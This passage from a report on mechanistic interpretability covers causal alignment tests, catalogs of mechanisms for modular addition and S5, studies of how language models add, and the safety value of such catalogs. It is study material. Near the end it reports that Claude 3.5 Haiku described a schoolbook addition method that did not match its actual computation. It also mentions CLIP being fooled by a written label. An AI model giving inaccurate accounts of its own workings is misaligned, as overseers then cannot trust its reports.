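u = A OR B, v = NOT (A AND B), output = u AND v.

For the input (1, 1), u is 1 and v is 0, so the output is 0. For the input (0, 1), v is 1. If we run the formula on (1, 1) again but replace v with its value from (0, 1), u and v are both 1, and the output changes to 1.

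If one neuron carries v, the same swap should work in the network. A researcher runs the network on (0, 1), records that neuron's activity, and then runs the network on (1, 1) while holding the neuron at the recorded value. The output should be 1. With four inputs to run and four to borrow from, each step has 16 swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the formula and the network agree, and alignment is perfect if it is 100% for every step.

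Such a swap can distinguish two algorithms. XOR can also be computed as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). If the neuron computed A AND NOT B, its value would be 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the swap would leave the output at 0.

In another XOR network, only four of the 56 formulas that the researchers tried matched perfectly, so causal alignment excluded most of the candidates. The four are also similar, since they all check whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Two of them assign these checks to the same neurons and merely reverse the 0s and 1s. The other two add a redundant step. Most people would call all four the same algorithm. Its location was less certain, because either of two neurons could encode whether at least one input is 1.

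Many of the labellings differ for a similar reason. One neuron in this network is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. Labelling it as a logic gate requires a boundary between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. A boundary at −0.003 makes the neuron a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1, while a boundary at 0.321 makes it a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if neither is. Both labels round off the same graded activations. Descriptions of waves in modular addition avoid this rounding because they predict the neurons' actual values. The huge counts therefore overstate how many distinct mechanisms an interpretability researcher would have to choose between, though some ambiguity remains.

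Alignment becomes much weaker evidence if researchers may look for a step in any function of the neurons, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then aligns perfectly with any algorithm. Their alignments reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The proof does not work if the function has to be linear. Researchers found waves in linear directions, so this result is less of a problem for the addition catalog than for an unrestricted search for an algorithm.

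### Holding out for one explanation

One response is to insist on a single explanation and look for stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest candidate is enough, because it is hard to justify rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving out any part.

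Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that there is one true explanation to find. They think a network that generalizes contains learned structure, and that an ideal explanation would describe how the network computes with it. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives match the network's activity at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is a stronger requirement than behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only the outputs. It would count against both labels for the graded neuron, since a logic gate has only two values and the neuron takes three clearly different ones.

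They support this view with the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. The argument is that it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth kept making correct new predictions. Similarly, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activity layer by layer, and still holds under interventions, is probably close to the truth.

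Successful predictions did little to decide between two good candidate explanations of the S5 networks. The matrix and coset accounts both made such predictions, which therefore support only what the two accounts have in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of an explanation one might consider faithful, but that account has a gap, and later work disputes the Clock algorithm itself.

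### Settling for prediction, or for more tests

One can also give up on uniqueness and require only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which some researchers warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network normally works. Others replied that the explanation still let them predict and manipulate the network. That standard is reasonable if the purpose is narrow and someone has tested the explanation for that purpose. It is not enough for attribution, because two rival explanations that give the same predictions for every change tried so far may give different predictions for the next one.

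Using several different tests is safer, as in the framework Méloux and colleagues recommend. But passing many tests means little if the rivals would pass them too. For example, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the neurons that a small language model uses to choose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the same 12 neurons also mattered for new questions.

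These results fit two accounts. The neurons might carry information about the particular capital, or they might supply a signal that is the same for every question. Yavuz distinguished the two by replacing the neurons' activity with their activity from other capital questions. The answer's lead hardly changed, and the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The answer depended on that constant signal, and he found no evidence that the neurons carried anything about the particular question.

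### Treating rivals as equivalent

Some rival explanations may not need separating. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied symbols were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of symbols also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeating the extraction under the same conditions produced different circuits. When the researchers trained small networks that used different parts for two rules, their tests detected the difference.

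Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define this kind of equivalence more generally. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an interpretation, one doesn't need to know what the interpretation is. The procedure, called Congruity, repeats these steps:

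1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that its behaviour does not depend on. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the first network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the second network. Activity counts as close if a linear function can turn one network's into the other's.
3. Do the same for the second network.

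If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer in only about half of the comparisons, or one of the two in each round on average, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is closer in every comparison, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They built six procedures by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure had high scores. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the networks that look for duplicates. On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of the models' circuits had found the same division.

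If the score between Model A and the unexamined third network were high, whatever researchers have established about Model A's mechanism would probably hold for the third network too. But Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone does not identify the interpretation, so someone still has to understand one of the two networks.

The test might also miss a shared algorithm in modular addition. Two networks that use the Pizza algorithm usually have different frequencies, and no linear function turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. Their internal activity would therefore be quite different, and they would probably score low on Congruity. Whether that score is right depends on whether the frequencies are part of the catalog entry or all Pizza networks belong to the same one.

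### Five conditions for attribution

The conditions below are this report's own proposal, based on what went wrong in the cases so far. They apply to claims that a particular network uses a particular entry.

The entry must predict the network's internals as well as its outputs. The Clock, for example, predicts that some layer holds the point at the summed angle in a form that the next step uses. The neuron that could be either NAND or NOR shows that numerical predictions are better than labels.

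The entry and its rivals must also predict different results for some intervention, and the actual result must favour the entry. Flipping both signs in an S5 network does not help, because the matrix and coset accounts both predict no change. Keeping only one circle in Model A is a better test, because only the Pizza's formula predicts failures at particular differences between the inputs. The rivals should include mundane explanations, such as neurons that supply a constant.

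Researchers must run the test on the network in question, or on a random sample of networks trained the same way. A sample supports only a probability that the entry explains the next network, and researchers should state that probability.

Researchers must measure what the entry leaves unexplained and test whether the network depends on it. Removing everything outside the predicted part is a good check, but good performance afterwards does not show that the prediction is right about the part that was kept. Even a small unexplained part may matter for a few inputs, as Model A's weaker circles do for nearly opposite numbers.

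Finally, they must consider that the network may use several mechanisms at once. If one part can produce an effect, other parts may be able to produce it too. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying in the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone made the models prefer the intermediate answer, here France, in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, either of two groups of neurons with no members in common was enough to do this.

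The four main cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Clock in Model B | Pizza in Model A | Coset circuits in 128 S5 networks | ρ-sets in 100 S5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts internal facts | Circles, but not the first layer's disc | Circles and midpoints | Values of single neurons; little about output weights | Neuron values and output weights |
| Wins where rivals disagree | Disputed: the logits favour it, the first layer does not | Yes against the Clock; no against other circuits with the same logits | Constant values favour it over arbitrary matrix entries; interventions did not decide | Higher guarantee than one version of the coset account; no deciding intervention |
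| Tested on the network itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remainder measured | Partly | About 1% of the variance in each circle's logits | Neurons that fit no subgroup, but not how the rest combine | Worst-case error for every input pair |
| Mixtures considered | Suggested for similar networks, not examined | Accompanying circles found and removed | Several subgroups in one network | Several representations in one network |

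By these conditions, the Pizza is well supported in Model A as a pattern in the logits, and the Clock in Model B is the weakest of the four attributions. For S5, the best candidates for explanation by a single entry are the individual networks in which the ρ-set explanation led to a high guarantee.

### A network nobody has opened

In all four cases, researchers examined the networks themselves. When they haven't examined a network, they have to reason from a sample. The following example shows how, using invented numbers.

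Suppose a catalog has two entries, A and B. Researchers analyze 100 randomly chosen runs and find that 80 use A and 20 use B. Somebody trains another network in the same way with a new seed. Before anyone looks inside, the chance that it uses A is about 80%. (With a sample of this size, the true share could easily lie anywhere between 71% and 87%.)

A quick test for A is also available, and it is positive for 95% of the networks that use A and 5% of those that use B. Out of 1,000 new networks, we expect 800 to use A and 200 to use B. Of these, 760 that use A and 10 that use B should test positive, so a network that tests positive has a 760/770, or 98.7%, probability of using A.

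This calculation assumes that every network uses either A or B. Suppose instead that the new network has a wider hidden layer than the sampled ones, and that the researchers think there is a 20% chance it uses an unlisted mechanism. If A and B keep their ratio of four to one, we would expect 640 out of 1,000 such networks to use A, 160 to use B and 200 to use something else. Of these, 608 of the A networks and 8 of the B networks would test positive.

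But nobody knows how many of the other 200 would test positive, because nobody has an example to try the test on. If 5% would, as for B, there are 10 more positive results, and the probability of A is 608/626, or 97.1%. If the unlisted mechanism resembles A in everything the test measures, all 200 are positive, and the probability of A is 608/816, or 74.5%, which is lower than the 80% we started with.

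| Prior chance of an unlisted mechanism | Chance of A after a positive test, if 5% of unlisted cases pass | The same, if all of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 74.5% |
| 50% | 92.7% | 42.9% |

A more accurate test for A hardly helps in the last column. Even if the test never confused A with B, a 20% prior chance of the unlisted mechanism would limit the probability of A to 640/840, or 76.2%. Repeating the test doesn't help either, since the unlisted mechanism passes every time. The researchers need a test that this mechanism would fail, but it is hard to design one without knowing what the mechanism is. The nearest substitute is to look inside the new network and measure how much A leaves unexplained.

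A sample can also lower the prior probability of a mechanism outside the catalog. If the 100 analyses would have recognized such a mechanism and found none, it probably occurs in fewer than 3% of networks trained in the same way. But if the analyses only sorted each network under the entry it resembled more, they provide little evidence about unlisted mechanisms, and some of the 80 networks counted under A may use a different mechanism.

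For the real catalogs, a prior of a few per cent would be hard to defend, because so many accurate networks failed the test for circles or did not fit the ρ-set description. Some of these networks may implement imperfect versions of listed entries. But until someone explains them, the bottom rows of the table describe a randomly chosen network better than the top rows do.

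## What the lists are worth for AI safety

AI safety researchers mostly worry about large language models, and small networks that add modulo 59 are harmless. But a catalog drawn from small networks could still suggest what to look for inside a larger model, or discourage people from trusting a model's mechanism just because its answers are good. It might also help developers sort trained networks by mechanism, or certify them. Studies of how language models add are the best test so far of whether the catalogs suggest useful hypotheses.

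### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from the Clock in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, language models with between 6 and 8 billion weights, all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

In all three models, the vector for a number was close to a combination of a straight line and four waves, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The researchers call this shape a helix. It suits decimal numbers well. On the circle for the wave with period 10, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, the same direction as 180°. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. The line and the slowest wave carry information about the sum's size.

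To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for the original number. In the layer where this worked best, the replacement raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the original number's actual vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. According to their analysis, attention carries the helices of the two numbers to the last position in the text. The hidden layers of neurons in blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later hidden layers turn it into an answer.

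It is less clear whether this is the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would multiply the waves, and they suggest that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models combine. A Pizza also produces waves in a + b, so finding those waves does not show how a model made them.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B quite differently, along with two versions of Llama 3. They studied single neurons in the middle and later layers. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or lies in a certain range. Many of these neurons slightly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because many of them raise it. The researchers call this a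 "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorization.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic performance. Researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. When they deleted all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less.

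Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* introduces their method, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute trained to imitate them. They found one path that estimates the sum as roughly 92, and another that uses something like a memorized table to get a last digit of 5 from 6 and 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In a text where the model has to predict a year, they replaced the table entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

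These descriptions overlap despite their different names. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 looks like one peak of a slower wave. The last-digit path in Claude serves the same function as a wave with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves matter but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

The accounts conflict over what happens between the inputs and the answer. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, the model first forms a representation of the sum, which later layers use. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this representation, because many neurons can independently make the right answer more likely. Deleting neurons cannot easily show which account is right. For example, deleting a neuron tuned to even sums should reduce accuracy most on even sums under either account.

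### August plus six

A more recent study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), has better evidence on this point. It found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. This result led the study to reject a hypothesis taken directly from the small networks, that the model moves around a circle of twelve months, like the Clock. The hypothesis was plausible because earlier work had found that language models place months and weekdays on circles.

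The researchers located the addition in layer 18 and copied activity in that layer from one question to another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the question had been. Copying from a question about August into an ordinary addition problem tended to produce 14. Overall, copying from questions about months into addition problems gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month.

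The extra 100 makes sense if the model represents the sum by waves. The researchers found waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so the waves alone cannot distinguish 14 from 114. Changing the waves to match a different sum also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This supports the idea of an intermediate sum, at least in this model. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, so other parts of the model probably contribute too.

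In layer 18, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons only reduced it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model's answers shifted towards neighbouring numbers. Nikankin and colleagues could fairly call these two neurons heuristics, but here they belong to an organized set.

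The mechanism may not match any entry on the list for small networks. On questions about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one set of weights to read the starting point and another to read the number to be added, then multiply the two results. A ReLU neuron can't multiply this way.

The small networks were a good guide to the components the language model uses, but not to its procedure. The language model also uses waves, though with periods that suit decimal numbers. The wrong hypothesis was still precise enough to test. It predicted a circle of months where the model combines its inputs, and the researchers could not reliably find one there until layers 22 to 25.

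For many questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", it had computed the right sum (30). When the researchers copied its activity on questions it got wrong into an addition problem, the model produced the right sum in 63% of the interventions. The error therefore often comes from converting the sum into a month, and the researchers have not worked out how the model does this.

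The catalog's hypotheses work better on networks that resemble the ones it came from. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a small transformer on modular sums, some of which used variables in place of numbers, and found that the known wave formula fit its neurons almost perfectly.

Language models that split numbers into digits may need different entries in the lists. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention Gemma-2-9B as one such model, whereas the open models in these studies treat a number like 95 as a single symbol. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer transformer that adds multi-digit numbers handles the digits in parallel streams and uses different algorithms for different positions.

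### One task, several mechanisms

A model might use several of the mechanisms in a task's catalog, each for different inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) argue in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual way of searching for circuits would hide this. Researchers collect examples of a task, measure how much each connection between the model's parts matters for each example, average the results, and take the connections with the highest averages as the circuit for the task.

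To show the problem, they combined two tasks that a version of Llama-3.1-8B handles differently, addition and keeping track of which object is in which box. They then overwrote everything outside each circuit and measured how well the circuit preserved the model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
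|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples does well on both tasks, so one cannot tell from its scores that it contains two mechanisms. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the circuit for boxes, and 28% with both.

The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with two or three people in a sentence, and found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three language models. They compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did.

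The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and none of them involves addition. Only five pairs involved addition, all in one model, and in three of them both circuits transferred. In one of the one-way cases, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the reverse, so the mechanism for three may include the one for two.

Even failure in both directions is inconclusive, because these circuits are lists of connections and do not specify an algorithm. Two circuits could carry out the same steps in different places. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can share a mechanism, though their evidence came from connections that worked across groups of inputs.

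Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. In each of the seven clearest cases, the method mostly put the two variants into different groups. The resulting circuits divided the examples clearly in four of these cases, while random groups showed some division in two. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping.

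There is also indirect evidence that a commercial model uses several mechanisms. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a formula to how accuracy falls as the numbers to be added get longer. The formula worked for two models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the models were made to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, it worked for all three. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro's errors were irregular because it normally switches between algorithms for different lengths. This remains a guess, since nobody looked inside the model.

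If a model can switch in this way, a claim about which algorithm it uses has to specify the inputs it covers. Evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers below 100 in a certain way would not show how it adds larger ones.

### Good answers and good mechanisms

A catalog with two algorithms that both solve the task also shows that a network can give the right answers without using the expected mechanism. For modular addition, being wrong about the mechanism would rarely matter. The Clock and the Pizza both give the right answer for every pair of inputs, so somebody who only wants sums can use either.

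Safety depends more on mechanisms that give the same answers on the tests but different answers elsewhere. For example, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random choices. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. A harder test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow although it contains the same words. Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

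A model that scores zero on such pairs may just be checking whether the same words appear, which works for many ordinary examples. McCoy and his colleagues did not trace the mechanisms, so their result is not a catalog in the sense used here. It does show that models with nearly equal scores can differ in ways that matter in use. BERT is old and small by current standards, so the experiment cannot show how much today's models vary from run to run.

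A better test, not an analysis of the weights, revealed the difference. But Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that testing can't cover everything when a system has too many possible inputs, and that predicting what it will do in new situations also requires understanding its functional organization, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. If they are right, safety needs an understanding of mechanisms as well as harder tests.

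Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in a system that scans luggage for weapons would be dangerous.

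The argument is much stronger for images than for modular addition, where every possible input can be tested in moments. It is also an argument for understanding the system that people use. A list of mechanisms found in other systems can help, but does not by itself provide that understanding.

Asking a model how it works is not a reliable way to find out which algorithm it uses. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer was the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The researchers had found that it used the two parallel paths instead.

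### Sorting and certifying networks

Researchers have sorted trained networks by mechanism, but only small ones. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) used the waves as a routine check on models trained to do modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. The researchers tested each successful model separately for each language and task. Keeping only the average and five waves in the hidden layer preserved the answers, and the models did not perform well without those waves. The researchers did not use the check for another task, choosing the larger of two numbers, because they had no reason to expect the same waves there.

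Certification has gone furthest with compact proofs, which guaranteed high accuracy for nearly half of Wu and colleagues' S5 networks. A developer could in principle train several networks and keep only the ones with such a guarantee. This would be pointless for S5, where one can check every input directly, but useful for a task with too many inputs to check, provided someone can still state exactly what the right answers are.

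Knowing a network's mechanism can also help people find particular errors. Quirke and Barez identified a rare kind of addition problem on which their network had a high loss, and used the network's algorithm to explain why. This finding would be more useful to an auditor than the algorithm's name, because it shows when not to rely on the network.

No published audit of a deployed model appears to have used such a catalog. Researchers traced the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, on selected prompts, but they did not try to certify the model or match its computation to a list of known mechanisms. Catalogs may be absent from audits partly because auditors ask whether a model would deceive its users or help with an attack. Nobody has exact rules for such behaviour, let alone a list of algorithms that produce it.

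### "Cannot be ruled out" and "does not do it"

How much a catalog helps depends on what someone wants to claim about a model. Suppose the luggage scanner has identified every weapon in a large set of test images. A safety team might warn that the scanner could be relying on written labels. Its developer might reply that this scanner does not use them.

The warning is justified if the weakness is possible, and CLIP is a trained image model that has it. The team doesn't have to examine the scanner's internals to justify putting labels on some objects and testing it again. A list of mechanisms is useful here even if none has been attributed to the scanner, because each entry suggests inputs on which the scanner might fail.

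But such warnings are too easy to make if "possible" only means that some choice of weights would produce the behaviour. A large enough network can store a special response to almost any input, so hardly any bad behaviour could be ruled out for any model, and the warning would not help anyone decide which model to examine first. A warning carries more weight if researchers have found the mechanism in trained networks, and more still if those networks had a similar design and similar training data to the model in question. To decide how much to spend on precautions, people also need an estimate of how likely the problem is.

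To support the reply, the developer must examine this particular scanner and do more than show that it has one good mechanism. The scanner might recognize weapons by their shape and still read labels, just as one network may use several circuits for the same task. The developer would have to look for a response to labels, test whether it affects the output, and measure how much of the scanner's behaviour remains unexplained. A good result for one kind of image may not hold for another, as the circuits for different variants of a task show.

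A proof that adding a label never changes the scanner's output could support the reply without establishing which mechanism the scanner uses. However, it is difficult to define all the relevant images and labels precisely enough for such a proof, whereas the corresponding definition for addition modulo 59 takes one line.

### What the lists cost

A catalog can make people overconfident if they force a new mechanism into a familiar entry. For example, Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle but does not use that circle to add them. Someone who knew the results on small networks could have seen the circle and reported a clock algorithm with a period of twelve. Feucht and colleagues avoided this mistake because they tested what happens where the model combines its inputs.

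Categories that researchers define by hand carry a similar risk. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicts. They acknowledge that the categories reflect patterns people recognize. A neuron can pass this test and still do something else on the problems that don't overlap. They left 9% of the important neurons unclassified, which helps. An auditor classifying whole networks should likewise leave those that fit no entry unclassified, and report how many there are.

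The other drawback is the effort that goes into toy tasks. Critics can fairly ask why safety researchers should spend years on S5 when commercial models are already in use. Kästner and Crook concede that their approach may take much more time and labour than other ways of explaining AI systems, but argue that being able to predict and control a system justifies the extra work. Their argument supports studying the systems people use, but it does not show that finding another algorithm for modular addition is worth the effort.

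A better defence of the toy tasks is that researchers can test their methods on them. Sun and Toneva, for example, could calibrate their comparison of networks on procedures they had built by hand. Work on modular addition and S5 also exposed mistakes in careful analyses, which would have been harder to notice in a language model. Much of this benefit comes from the first few entries in a list, though. For safety, a complete list for modular addition would probably be worth less than a short list for a task where the mechanisms give different answers outside the usual tests.
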